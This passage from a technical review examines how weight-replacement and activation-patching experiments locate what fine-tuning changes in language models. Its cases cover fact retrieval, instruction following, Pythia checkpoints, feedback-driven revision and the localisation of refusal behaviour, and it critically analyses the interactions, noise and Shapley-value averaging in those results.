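The weights at "with" can retrieve a fact, but that doesn't show which of them do it. Fine-tuning taught both the format of film texts and the facts themselves, so a direct swap between base and fine-tuned models would mix the effects of the two. Nief and colleagues therefore also compared models that had both learned the format.

For this they used the *reversal curse*, a failure that other researchers reported in 2023. A model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" usually can't complete "Nicolas Cage starred in a movie with", although the relation is symmetric. Nief and colleagues trained one model on sentences in both directions and another on paraphrases in which Herzog always came first. Both training sets included the actors and the format, but only the first model could answer in the reverse direction. They then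 copied components from the first model into the second, at the last word only.

In Gemma and Llama, copying the output projection and the feedforward matrices recovered nearly as much accuracy as copying the full attention and feedforward blocks. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Copying the feedforward matrices without the output projection lowered top-5 accuracy "by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama3". These figures could be percentage points or shares of the earlier accuracy, but the loss is large either way.

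Nief and colleagues had expected one of the feedforward block's two projections, up or down, to matter more than the other. Either one combined with the output projection recovered some accuracy, but good results required both the up-projection and the down-projection, as the algebra of a neuron would suggest.

They interpret the result to mean that the new output projection writes something into the residual stream that triggers the right response from the late feedforward networks. They add that the rest of the attention mechanism appears to have little effect. The experiment tests this fairly for the query matrix, but not for the key and value matrices. The keys and values that the last word, "with", reads at "Nicolas Cage" are computed with the weights in use at the actor's name, which the experiment did not exchange. New key and value matrices at "with" change only what that word reads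 from itself, so they were unlikely to show much effect, however fine-tuning had changed them.

The output projection doesn't have this limitation, since it acts at the reading word on everything the heads collect there. It does matter in this experiment, but the comparison with keys and values doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the fact there rather than in the key and value weights. Shao and Wu swapped weights at every word, so their result for the output projection doesn't depend on this asymmetry, but they tested reasoning rather than facts.

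A further experiment supports the view that the weights at the actor's name do more than store the fact. Nief and colleagues combined a pretrained model, a *task model* fine-tuned on the same kind of text about other actors, and a *relation model* fine-tuned on the facts in the test. At the final word, the last half of the layers used the task model's query, key and value matrices and the relation model's output and feedforward matrices. They then used some of the task model's components at the actor's name and left everything else pretrained.

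Using the task model's query, key and value matrices at the entity gave a top-5 accuracy of 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Adding its output projection there raised accuracy further. Using its feedforward matrices gave about the same accuracy as leaving the weights there unchanged. Since the task model had never been trained on the tested facts, its weights can't have supplied the co-star's name. They may have produced keys and values that fit the queries at the last word, or a clearer representation of who the actor is.

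In the main result, when using fine-tuned weights at "Keanu Reeves" improves on using them only at "with", some of the gain may come from a better match between the two positions and the rest from retrieving the fact early. Replacing all the weights at the entity can't separate these contributions. An experimenter could instead use the relation model's weights at the last word and compare the task model's weights with the relation model's at the entity. Both should match the format equally well.

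The component results also appear to conflict with earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who found in 2023 that switching off attention harmed the retrieval of facts more than switching off feedforward networks. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to weight replacement leaving earlier computations intact. Another explanation is that the two experiments measure different things. Switching off attention removes everything it does, including finding the actor's name. The reversal experiment keeps a working attention block in both models and measures only how a change to it affects the answer. Attention can therefore be necessary for retrieving a fact even if learning that fact hardly changes the attention block.

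The later version's abstract places the fact-specific step in the feedforward networks of the final layers and describes the attention mechanisms as task-specific. The earlier abstract also placed that step in the output of attention. The later wording fits the idea that feedforward weights associate one name with another, but the losses of 29% and 41% show that in these models those weights needed the output projection to make the association well.

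None of this explains the enrichment route. GPT2-XL and Pythia had weak recall at the last word, so Nief and colleagues focused the component tests on the other two models and left enrichment in GPT2-XL and Pythia for future work. They suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, which would help them retrieve a fact even when the entity's representation doesn't contain it. This remains a guess, because the four models also differ in depth, normalization, position embeddings and training data.

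### Gentler training and ordinary text

The single routes may be strong partly because the fine-tuning was unusually intensive. In the main experiment, each model was trained for ten passes over its templated examples. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of the learning rate, no weight decay and 10,000 additional examples from web text and film reviews. They found a similar pattern, but each route alone was weaker.

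They also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five rephrasings of each article. Using the fine-tuned weights at both the entity and the last word again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else did no better than the original model. Each position alone recovered less than it had with the templates, so little that they reported top-50 accuracy alongside top-5. Twenty films is a small sample, and the model might have read about some of them before their release. The result is still useful evidence that the two positions matter outside templates too, but it gives less support to the claim that either can work alone.

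Testing every assignment to three parts of a prompt also leaves most possible hybrids untested. TinyLlama has 154 matrices, so a position-dependent mask for a seven-token prompt has 1,078 entries and allows about $3 \times 10^{324}$ hybrids. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that features may interact or cancel in ways their selection would miss. For instance, replacing all layers at the entity can't show whether the fact enters there once or several times.

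In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg used activation patching in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to search for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can produce a given fact about it. They found more than one such set for the same entity and fact, often with gaps between the layers. If newly learned facts behave the same way, restoring base weights in a single layer at "Reeves" might change nothing, because another set of layers could still retrieve the fact.

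## Weight replacement compared with activation patching

In the toy model, activation patching and weight replacement gave different results for component B because fine-tuning had also changed the component before it. Sun and colleagues applied both techniques to the same pairs of language models and found that they mostly pick out different components.

This study uses cross-model activation patching, with one prompt and two models, as Prakash and colleagues had already done in 2024. The more common two-prompt version works badly for instructions, because changing the instruction also changes what counts as a good answer.

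### An internal direction as the outcome measure

The pairs were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing the whole answer in capitals or using no commas. A model can break such an instruction anywhere in a long answer, so the probability of a single next token is a poor measure of success. Sun and colleagues instead looked for a direction in the residual stream that appears when the prompt contains the instruction.

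For each task, they took several hundred prompts and made a copy of each without the instruction. They ran the instruction-tuned model on both versions and averaged the difference between the residual streams at one chosen token position. With $z_l$ for the residual stream after layer $l$, $x_i$ for a prompt and $\tilde{x}_i$ for its copy, the direction is

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_l(x_i) - z_l(\tilde{x}_i)\big]$$

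This gives one direction per layer. To choose one, they *steered* the base model by adding each direction to its residual stream as it ran, and kept the layer where steering recovered the most accuracy. The default for the 3B model was layer 17 of 28. The measure $F(\theta, x)$ is the similarity between the chosen direction and the residual stream at that layer when a model with weights $\theta$ processes prompt $x$.

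The recovery score of a component $c$ is then

$$E_w(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_x\left[\frac{F(\theta(\gamma_c), x) - F(\theta_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(\theta_{\text{ft}}, x) - F(\theta_{\text{base}}, x)}\right]$$

If the similarity is 0.1 in the base model, 0.5 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 after the swap, the score is 0.25. The score for activation patching has the same denominator but uses the similarity from the patched run in the numerator, so the two scores are on the same scale. Because the formula divides for each prompt before averaging, a few prompts on which the base and fine-tuned models barely differ could dominate the mean. If they differ by only 0.01 on a prompt, for example, a rise of 0.05 counts as 500% recovery.

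For a neuron, Sun and colleagues copy its gate column, up column and down row. For a head, they copy only its columns of $W_Q$ and its rows of $W_O$, since several heads may share keys and values.

### Replacing the swap with a gradient

The 3B model has 229,376 neurons, and the exact score requires a separate hybrid for each of them. Sun and colleagues therefore also use a first-order approximation:

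$$F(\theta(\gamma_c), x) - F(\theta_{\text{base}}, x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta_p\, \frac{\partial F(\theta_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

Each weight $p$ in the component contributes its change during fine-tuning, $\Delta_p$, times the slope of $F$ with respect to that weight in the base model. Dividing the sum of these contributions by the same gap as before gives the approximate recovery score. One backward pass computes the slopes for every weight, so the method can score all components at once.

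The approximation ignores curvature and any interaction between weights that change together. Suppose that a neuron's gate factor stays at 1 on some input, while its up factor and its down weight both rise from 1 to 2. The neuron's contribution is the product of all three, so it rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Both slopes are 1 at the starting point, so the approximation predicts a gain of 2. If the up factor and the down weight instead rise from 0 to 1, the true gain is 1, but the predicted gain is 0 because both slopes start at 0.

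| Model | Agreement on the top 20 heads | Agreement on the top 1,000 neurons | Time for exact neuron scores | Time for approximate neuron scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | about 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | about 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | about 20 days | 28 seconds |

These levels of agreement are far above chance. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons in the 3B model would have about four in common. But in the 13B model, half of the neurons that the approximation ranks highest are missing from the exact list. (An appendix describes the neuron comparison as covering the top ten feedforward layers, so it isn't entirely clear what the agreement refers to.)

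The errors matter because the neuron rankings depend on the approximation. The paper's main text presents the approximation as a way to shortlist components for exact tests. But according to the appendix, Sun and colleagues used the approximate scores directly to locate neurons and ran exact single-neuron swaps only in a limited set of cases, to compare running times. They then copied the real weights of whole groups of highly ranked neurons, which tests the ranking as a whole but not any one neuron's position in it.

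### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

On the task of writing in capitals, activation patching in the 3B model gave the highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight replacement gave the highest scores to neurons in the early layers. The two lists of top components overlapped little, and the larger models showed a similar separation.

Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that early neurons carry the change that fine-tuning made, so they call these neurons candidate "source-side carriers". In their account, middle-layer heads gather the resulting information and route it into the chosen direction, and later neurons turn it into output.

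They tested the account by changing groups of components before the layer where they read the direction. Ablating a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance on the task, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. The neurons that weight replacement ranked highest had larger effects in both tests. These neurons also acted collectively, since no single neuron accounted for the behaviour but ablating a fairly small group could make performance collapse.

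Sun and colleagues also traced the inputs of the top 20 heads from activation patching. For each head, they found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported the input that head needed. Weight replacement had also picked out 34% to 37% of these neurons on average, depending on the model, and 54% to 57% for the best-matching head. This fits the idea that early neurons supply the middle heads, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the overlap follows from the arithmetic. Both neuron scores multiply the same weight differences by gradients of the same measure, and the traced score counts the part of a neuron's influence that passes through the head's input.

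The attention patterns are also ambiguous. The important heads attended to the instruction much more in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of routing rather than storage. But new query or key weights in those heads could produce the same change.

### Gate, up and down weights taken separately

A neuron's score combines three sets of weights, so Sun and colleagues also ranked neurons by the gate column alone, the up column alone, the down row alone, and gate and up together. The gate-only and up-only rankings each shared a substantial part of their neurons with the full ranking, while the down-only ranking shared much less. Of the four restricted rankings, gate and up together selected the neurons that restored the most behaviour across the six tasks, and up alone did better than gate alone.

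These results suggest that instruction tuning mostly changed when and how strongly these neurons activate, and less what they write. But the evidence partly reflects the relative sizes of the parts of the score. A neuron's approximate score is the sum of its gate, up and down parts, so the part that varies most between neurons will produce a ranking close to the full one.

The result also differs from what Nief and colleagues found for newly learned facts, where good recall at the last word required both the up-projection and the down-projection. The difference between the tasks may explain this. An early neuron that learns to respond to "use capital letters" can perhaps reuse a direction it already wrote, while a late neuron that helps name a new co-star may have to write a new one.

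Gate weights changed especially strongly during instruction tuning, yet selecting neurons by their up columns worked better.

### How far the early neurons are a source

Copying fine-tuned weights into a base model favours early components, regardless of where fine-tuning stored an ability. A neuron in layer 2 receives nearly the same input in both models, so its new weights still operate on the kind of input they were trained with. But a head copied into layer 14 receives the output of 13 base layers. If it learned to respond to a signal that only the fine-tuned early layers produce, that signal is missing and the head scores zero.

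Activation patching has the opposite bias, because the effect it measures for a middle head includes the effects of earlier changes. In the toy model, fine-tuning raised both weights by 1. The earlier component, A, still has the larger effect under weight replacement (2, against 1 for B), while B has the larger effect under activation patching (3, against 2 for A). Some separation between early and middle layers would therefore appear even if fine-tuning had changed both equally.

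Restoring a middle head's base weights in the fine-tuned model would test the head with the inputs it was trained on. The ablation experiment may already have done this, since Sun and colleagues write that restoration and ablation use the same replacement operation. If ablating a head meant restoring its base weights, the sharp fall in performance shows that the middle heads' own weight changes were necessary and that those heads are not mere relays. If ablation meant switching the heads off, the fall could reflect the loss of what they had learned in pretraining.

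The choice of weights also puts heads at a disadvantage. A head's recorded output reflects any changes to its keys and values, but the weight swap leaves out the key and value matrices. A head that fine-tuning changed mainly through its value matrix would therefore score well under activation patching but badly under weight replacement, and would look like a router. In Llama-2-13B, each head has its own key and value weights, so swapping all four matrices would have been unambiguous.

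Some of the restoration tests compare equal percentages of heads and neurons, which gives neurons a further advantage. Based on the 3B model's dimensions, 5% of its neurons contain about 106 million weights, while the query and output slices of 5% of its heads contain about 26 million.

The outcome measure does not detect components that help the model follow an instruction without strengthening the chosen direction. It also cannot detect the effects of components after layer 17, because the experimenter reads the direction at that layer. For the later layers, Sun and colleagues instead measured the distance between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the fine-tuned model.

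There is some evidence that the direction is relevant to behaviour. Sun and colleagues recovered a substantial part of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on IFEval by copying only the top 5% of its heads and neurons into the base model. Components chosen by weight replacement consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching. We should expect this, because weight replacement selects components by the effect of copying their weights, so the comparison doesn't show that activation patching chose unimportant components.

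The study used only the six IFEval tasks for which the extracted directions steered the base model well enough. This selection favours behaviours that a single direction in the middle or later layers can control, and such control is also part of the study's explanation for its results. A behaviour that depends on many directions, or on a different one at each point in an answer, might show a different pattern. Even among the six tasks, the top components differed considerably, and the 2,000 neurons chosen for one task usually helped most on that task.

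Sun and colleagues also used their scores to merge several specialized versions of Llama-2-13B, giving each version more weight in the components where it scored higher. Merging a code model and an instruction-following model this way gave 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for plain averaging. But the instruction-following model alone scored 35.5%. Both merged models beat the model whose ability they were meant to preserve, so the improvement can't come only from having located that ability. The scores are useful for merging, but the merging results are weak evidence that early neurons are the source.

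### Moving a mature head into an earlier checkpoint

A study of pretraining suggests that the division between neurons that store information and heads that route it doesn't hold in general. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) compared early and final checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using the final checkpoint in place of a fine-tuned model.

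The prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". For a period early in training, the models favor the repeated name, "John". At its worst checkpoint, the 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, although its general text prediction was still improving.

To find the attention head that did most to support the right name in each final model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with an average and chose the head whose replacement did the most damage. In the 160M model, this head directs 93% of its attention from the last word to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. At the worst checkpoint, the same head directs less than 1% to the second "John".

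They then copied the head's mature query, key, value and output weights into the worst checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated name, so a positive number means the model scores "Mary" higher.

| Model | Early checkpoint | With the mature head | Share of the gap to the final model closed | Accuracy with the mature head | Loss in the final model when an average replaces the head's output |
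|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% | 1.59 |

Copying one head's weights was enough to reverse the preference on average in all three models. These heads are in the middle or later layers, where weight replacement had little effect in the instruction-tuning study. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Dahiya and Blondin copied all four matrices, chose a head already known to matter in the final model, and studied a task that one head can affect strongly. Their comparison also spans most of pretraining, during which the head acquired a function it barely had before, whereas instruction tuning may only adjust heads that already work.

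Dahiya and Blondin distinguish this transplant from inserting the mature head's output. The transplant's success shows that the early model already supplied enough of the information the head needs, in directions the mature weights can still read. Comparing the two results for the same head would show how much of the remaining gap comes from inputs that had not yet matured and how much comes from other components.

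The same study shows that activation patching can mislead. Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the residual stream at the second "John" with values from a prompt that had a different name in that position. In the 160M model, this improved the difference between the two names by 0.953 at the worst checkpoint and reduced it by 4.123 in the final model. Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects, +0.920 and −4.126. The effect therefore came almost entirely from destroying the original state, not from the content of the replacement.

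Cross-model patching needs the same check, because an inserted output can help simply by removing a harmful one. Weight replacement needs it too, because copying in new weights always removes the old ones.

### Exchanging base and instruct weights in both directions

Both studies focus mainly on the sufficiency test. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) exchanged weights in both directions between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and transplanted activations in the same pairs. They studied how models revise a text after receiving exact feedback from a program about what is wrong with it, for example that it is ten words too long.

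The swapped units are much larger than a head or a matrix. Each swap covers eight to eleven consecutive layers, including all their attention, feedforward and normalization weights. Some swaps also include an *output package*, which consists of the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. For comparison, other swaps use sets of nonconsecutive layers.

In the table, an edit goes in the right direction if it shortens a text that is too long or lengthens one that is too short. "Final success" means that the text meets all the requirements within eight revisions.

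| Model and layers | Base weights placed in the instruct model | Instruct weights placed in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8–15 | final success falls | edits in the right direction rise from 25.0% to 59.4% |
| Qwen, 0–8 | final success falls by 6.5 points | edits that increase the error rise by 28.1 points (with the output package) |
| Qwen, 9–17 | final success falls by 5.2 points | edits that increase the error rise by 31.3 points (with the output package) |
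| Gemma, 21–30 | final success falls by 29.8 points | edits in the right direction rise from 51.0% to 75.0% |
| Gemma, 31–41 | final success falls by 22.9 points | edits in the right direction fall from 51.0% to 36.5% |

Restoring base weights hurt performance in every case, but inserting instruct weights helped in only two cases, and only partly. In Llama, adding the output package to layers 8–15 raised the share of edits in the right direction to 81.25%, but the edits were often the wrong size, and the hybrid completed only 10 of 120 revision tasks. The best Gemma hybrid completed 11 of 120, compared with 1 for the base model. That result comes from the exploratory part of the study, and Jiang and colleagues had not finished the experiment meant to confirm it.

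Inserting activations produced similar results in Llama. Jiang and colleagues replaced the base model's residual stream with the instruct model's values, either after layers 8–15 or after the last layer. The share of edits in the right direction rose by 20.8 to 29.2 points, but the size of the edits became less accurate. Activation transplants did not meet the study's criteria in any of the three model pairs. Those criteria required the expected effects in both directions.

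The comparison between weights and activations is indirect because the two interventions covered different tokens. The activation transplant affected only the tokens of the feedback message as the model read the prompt, whereas the new weights acted on every token, including the revised text as the model wrote it. The transplanted residual stream also included the effects of layers before the chosen band.

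The results for restored weights also need careful interpretation, because replacing nine or more layers can damage a model in many ways. In Gemma, restoring layers 31–41 made the model repeat earlier drafts less often, but its final texts missed the target length by 119 more words on average. In Qwen, the restored layers met criteria that included a comparison with an equally large set of non-consecutive layers, so general damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The instruct weights in those Qwen layers are necessary for the instruct model's normal performance, yet the same weights made revision worse in the base model, possibly because they work well only alongside the instruct weights in the other layers.

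## When the effects of replaced components do not add up

In the Qwen models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the same band of layers made the instruct model better at revision and the base model worse. No single number for "the effect of these layers" fits both results, because the effect depends on the weights around them. The *interaction* of two replacements measures this dependence. If $f$ is the measure of behaviour and every other component stays the same, then

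$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

In the toy model, using the new weights for A alone adds 2, using them for B alone adds 1, and using them for both adds 4, so the interaction is $6 - 4 - 3 + 2 = 1$.

The same four terms can be grouped differently:

$$I = \big[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{A})\big] - \big[f(\text{B}) - f(\text{neither})\big]$$

The first bracket is what the fine-tuned model loses from restoring B's base weight, $6 - 4 = 2$. The second is what B's new weight adds to the base model, $3 - 2 = 1$. The interaction is the result of the necessity test on B minus the result of the sufficiency test, and the same calculation for A also gives $3 - 2 = 1$. In a model with many components, this difference for one component is its interaction with all the others taken together.

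Whether two components interact also depends on the scale of the measure. If we take the logarithm of the toy model's output, the interaction disappears, because $6 \times 2 = 4 \times 3$. A's new weight doubles the output and B's raises it by half, whether or not the other weight has been replaced. The choice of scale matters a great deal when the measure is a count of successes.

### Copying refusal into a base model

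Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from models trained to refuse harmful requests into matching models without that training. In the first pair, RealSafe-R1-7B is the fine-tuned model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the base model. The safety training used about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them direct harmful queries and the rest jailbreak prompts. The second pair consists of saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B. (Its fine-tuned model started from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the receiving model was the plain pretrained version, the swaps carry over instruction tuning as well as safety training.)

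For each of three benchmarks of harmful requests, they kept 30 prompts that the fine-tuned model refused and the base model answered. So copying nothing from the fine-tuned model into the base model should give 0 refusals, and copying everything should give 30. They checked all the answers by hand.

| Weights copied into the base model | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | Qwen pair: SGXSTest | Qwen pair: AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | Llama pair: SGXSTest | Llama pair: AdvBench |
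|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices, all layers | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedforward matrices, all layers | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The feedforward matrices transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention matrices in every comparison. They also transferred unwanted refusals. In the Qwen pair, the feedforward hybrid refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the attention hybrid refused none. On a larger set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, filtered in the same way, the feedforward hybrid refused 61 harmful and 33 harmless prompts, while the attention hybrid refused 8 harmful and 2 harmless ones. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mostly on the feedforward weights.

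That conclusion is sound for the sufficiency test. But the feedforward hybrid also tests necessity, because it is the fine-tuned model with its attention matrices, embeddings and normalization gains restored to their base values. On SGXSTest, this restoration reduced the Llama pair's refusals from 30 to 4. The restored weights were therefore jointly necessary for 26 of the 30 refusals, even though copying the attention matrices alone produced none. Those 26 refusals required both the fine-tuned feedforward weights and at least some of the other fine-tuned weights.

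The two halves of the network show the same pattern. In all six columns, their separate refusals add up to less than 30, so the interaction between them is positive. Ignoring the embeddings, it ranges from 2 for the Qwen pair on AdvBench to 26 for the Llama pair on SGXSTest.

### Blocks of feedforward layers

Zong and colleagues then divided the feedforward matrices into blocks of four layers, seven blocks in the Qwen pair and eight in the Llama pair, and copied one block at a time. If the blocks' effects were additive, the refusals from copying each block alone would sum to the number from copying all the blocks together.

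| Pair and benchmark | Sum of the single-block refusals | Refusals with all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 47 | 27 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 3 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 17 |

The two pairs deviate in opposite directions. In the Qwen pair, the combined effect of the blocks is at most the sum of their separate effects, while in the Llama pair nearly every refusal requires several blocks at once. Someone who tested the Llama blocks only one at a time would conclude that the feedforward weights have almost nothing to do with refusal.

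The totals for the Qwen pair on SGXSTest are equal partly because the blocks' deviations from additivity happened to cancel. Layers 12–15 produced no refusals alone but added 4 when three other blocks were already in place. Layers 4–7 produced 3 refusals alone but removed 1 when added last.

To see how the blocks combine, Zong and colleagues used *greedy selection*. Starting from the base model, they repeatedly added whichever remaining block produced the most refusals, until all seven were included. In the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, the counts were 7, 11, 16, 17, 21, 24 and 19, so six blocks produced more refusals than all seven. On the 100 harmful prompts, the counts were 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and 61. The count fell at some step in five of the six searches on the original benchmarks, and Zong and colleagues infer that adding safety-trained weights can make a model refuse less.

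Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, which is the paper's main evidence that refusal is concentrated at that depth. For the Llama pair, however, this evidence is very weak. Layers 8–11 led the next best block by 2 refusals to 1 on TwinPrompt and by 1 to 0 on AdvBench. On SGXSTest, no block produced any refusals, so the choice was made by a tie-breaking rule that counted other safe answers. The evidence for the Qwen pair is better, but even there layers 8–11 led by only 13 to 11 on the 100 prompts.

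A block's place in a greedy order is also a poor guide to its importance. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, layers 20–23 came last because some other block had looked at least as useful at every earlier step. Adding them raised the count from 12 to 21, the largest gain in the search.

### Random variation in the counts

The experiment sampled the models' outputs at a temperature of 0.6, so the same hybrid can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. If the seventh block made no real difference on TwinPrompt and exactly five prompts changed, all five would change in the same direction with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$. If other prompts changed in the opposite direction, the fall from 24 to 19 would be even weaker evidence. The same calculation for the fall from 64 to 61 gives 1/4.

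Greedy selection makes the count more likely to fall at the last step. At six blocks, the search keeps the better of two hybrids, and the higher of two noisy counts tends to be an overestimate. At seven blocks, only one hybrid is left, so selection does not inflate its count.

A further test gives a rough idea of the noise. Zong and colleagues ran the Qwen hybrids from the three greedy orders on 30 harmless prompts from a fourth benchmark, OR-Bench. The last hybrid in each order contains all seven blocks, so the three final hybrids are the same model, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts. If the prompts were also the same, a difference of 3 in 30 can arise from sampling alone.

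The evidence that extra blocks reduce refusal is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that the blocks' effects aren't additive, since noise of this size can't explain the difference between a sum of 3 refusals and the observed 21.

Zong and colleagues tested every combination of layers 8–11 of the Qwen pair, so they could calculate every pairwise interaction. On TwinPrompt, replacing layers 8 and 10 gave 3 and 2 refusals separately and 7 together, an interaction of +2. On AdvBench, replacing layers 8 and 9 gave 6 and 5 separately but only 2 together, an interaction of −9.

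| Layers | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | −2 | −5 | −9 |
| 8 and 10 | +2 | −6 | −7 |
| 8 and 11 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 9 and 10 | +1 | −2 | −5 |
| 9 and 11 | +1 | −5 | −6 |
| 10 and 11 | +1 | −2 | −5 |

These figures assume that $f(\text{neither})$ is 0. But the filter guarantees only that the base model answered each request once, with a limit of 1,200 tokens. It might refuse several on a second run with the hybrids' limit of 2,000 tokens, and none of the published tables includes such a run. Each refusal by the base model would raise all six interactions in a column by 1. If it refused 5 of the AdvBench prompts, the last column would become −4, −2, 0, 0, −1 and 0, and the single layers would also have almost no effect. The base model would probably refuse fewer than 5, since some hybrids refused only 2 of those prompts, but the size of these interactions can't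 be trusted without the actual number.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the joint effect of several activation patches equals the sum of the single effects plus one term for every pair, triple and larger group. The same algebra applies to weights. On AdvBench, the single-layer counts add up to 20 and the pair terms to −37, so the larger groups would have to contribute +27 to give the 10 refusals that all four layers produced together. We would expect adding and subtracting noisy counts to produce large terms of opposite sign that nearly cancel, so this is another reason to doubt the AdvBench column.

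The filtered prompts can also make additive contributions look like interactions. Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the model refuses with the complete set of new weights. Because refusal is all or nothing, their counts have the same threshold problem as top-5 accuracy. The new weights in each half of the network may move the model toward refusal but produce no refusals alone, much as Sun and colleagues' early neurons had large effects only as a group. A continuous measure, such as how much more probable a refusal is than an answer, would avoid this threshold problem. Zong and colleagues also note that their 100-prompt check used the same filter, so it doesn't show how the hybrids would behave on ordinary requests.

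### Averaging over orders

In the toy model, B adds 1 if we insert it first and 2 if we insert it after A. One way to get a single number for B is to average over the possible orders. This average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. For $n$ components,

$$\phi_c = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(P_\pi(c)\cup\{c\}\big) - f\big(P_\pi(c)\big)\Big]$$

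where $\pi$ runs over all orders and $P_\pi(c)$ is the set of components that come before $c$. The toy model has two orders, so B gets $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$ and A gets $(2+3)/2 = 2.5$. The values add up to the total gain of 4.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this method to the units of a neural network, with the network's performance as the winnings. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) uses it to decide how strongly to compress each layer of a language model. It uses Shapley values rather than testing layers in isolation because compressing one layer changes the input to later layers, which may amplify, suppress or compensate for the error. For hybrid models, the only change is that components outside the set have their base weights instead of being absent or compressed.

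Zong and colleagues didn't calculate Shapley values, but their complete table for layers 8–11 makes it possible. For AdvBench, with the base model again counted as 0, the results are:

| Layer | Refusals added when inserted first | Refusals added when inserted last | Average over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 11 | 10 |

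When each layer is inserted first, the four layers seem to account for twice as many refusals as they produce together. The averages add up to the correct total, and they separate layer 9 from the others, which the single-layer counts don't. Averaging also changes the ranking on TwinPrompt. Layer 8 gives the most refusals alone, and Zong and colleagues single it out as the most important of the four, but layer 10 has the highest average, at 2.6 against 1.6 for layer 8. The noise in the counts affects these averages too.

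*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that the number of model runs needed to compute exact Shapley values grows as $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of components. Four layers require 16 hybrids, seven blocks require 128, and 28 single layers would require about 268 million. Experimenters can instead estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which components are replaced.

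Averaging also hides how the components' effects depend on each other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes how the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the components involved. Suppose two matrices together add 2 to some score. They might each add 1 independently. They might add nothing alone, like a new query matrix and a new key matrix whose effect lies entirely in their cross term. Or they might be duplicates that each add 2 alone. In all three cases, each matrix has a Shapley value of 1. But to remove the behaviour completely from the fine-tuned model, an experimenter would have to restore both matrices if they are independent or duplicates, and only one if neither has an effect alone.

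The average also gives weight to hybrids that may barely work, while a question about the fine-tuned model concerns only what that model would lose without a component. The values for inserting a component first (sufficiency within the chosen set of components) and last (necessity within that set) are therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

### Dependence and redundancy

Knowing that two components interact doesn't tell us why. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the causes in activation patching, where the question is how far a head's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the original prompt or an altered one. The dependence has the same four-term form as $I$. For a smooth measure of behaviour, they prove that

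$$|I| \le \|\delta_M\| \; \|\delta_B\| \; \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes, and $\nabla^2\Psi$ measures the curvature of the later layers' response. If this response is linear, the interaction is zero however large the changes are.

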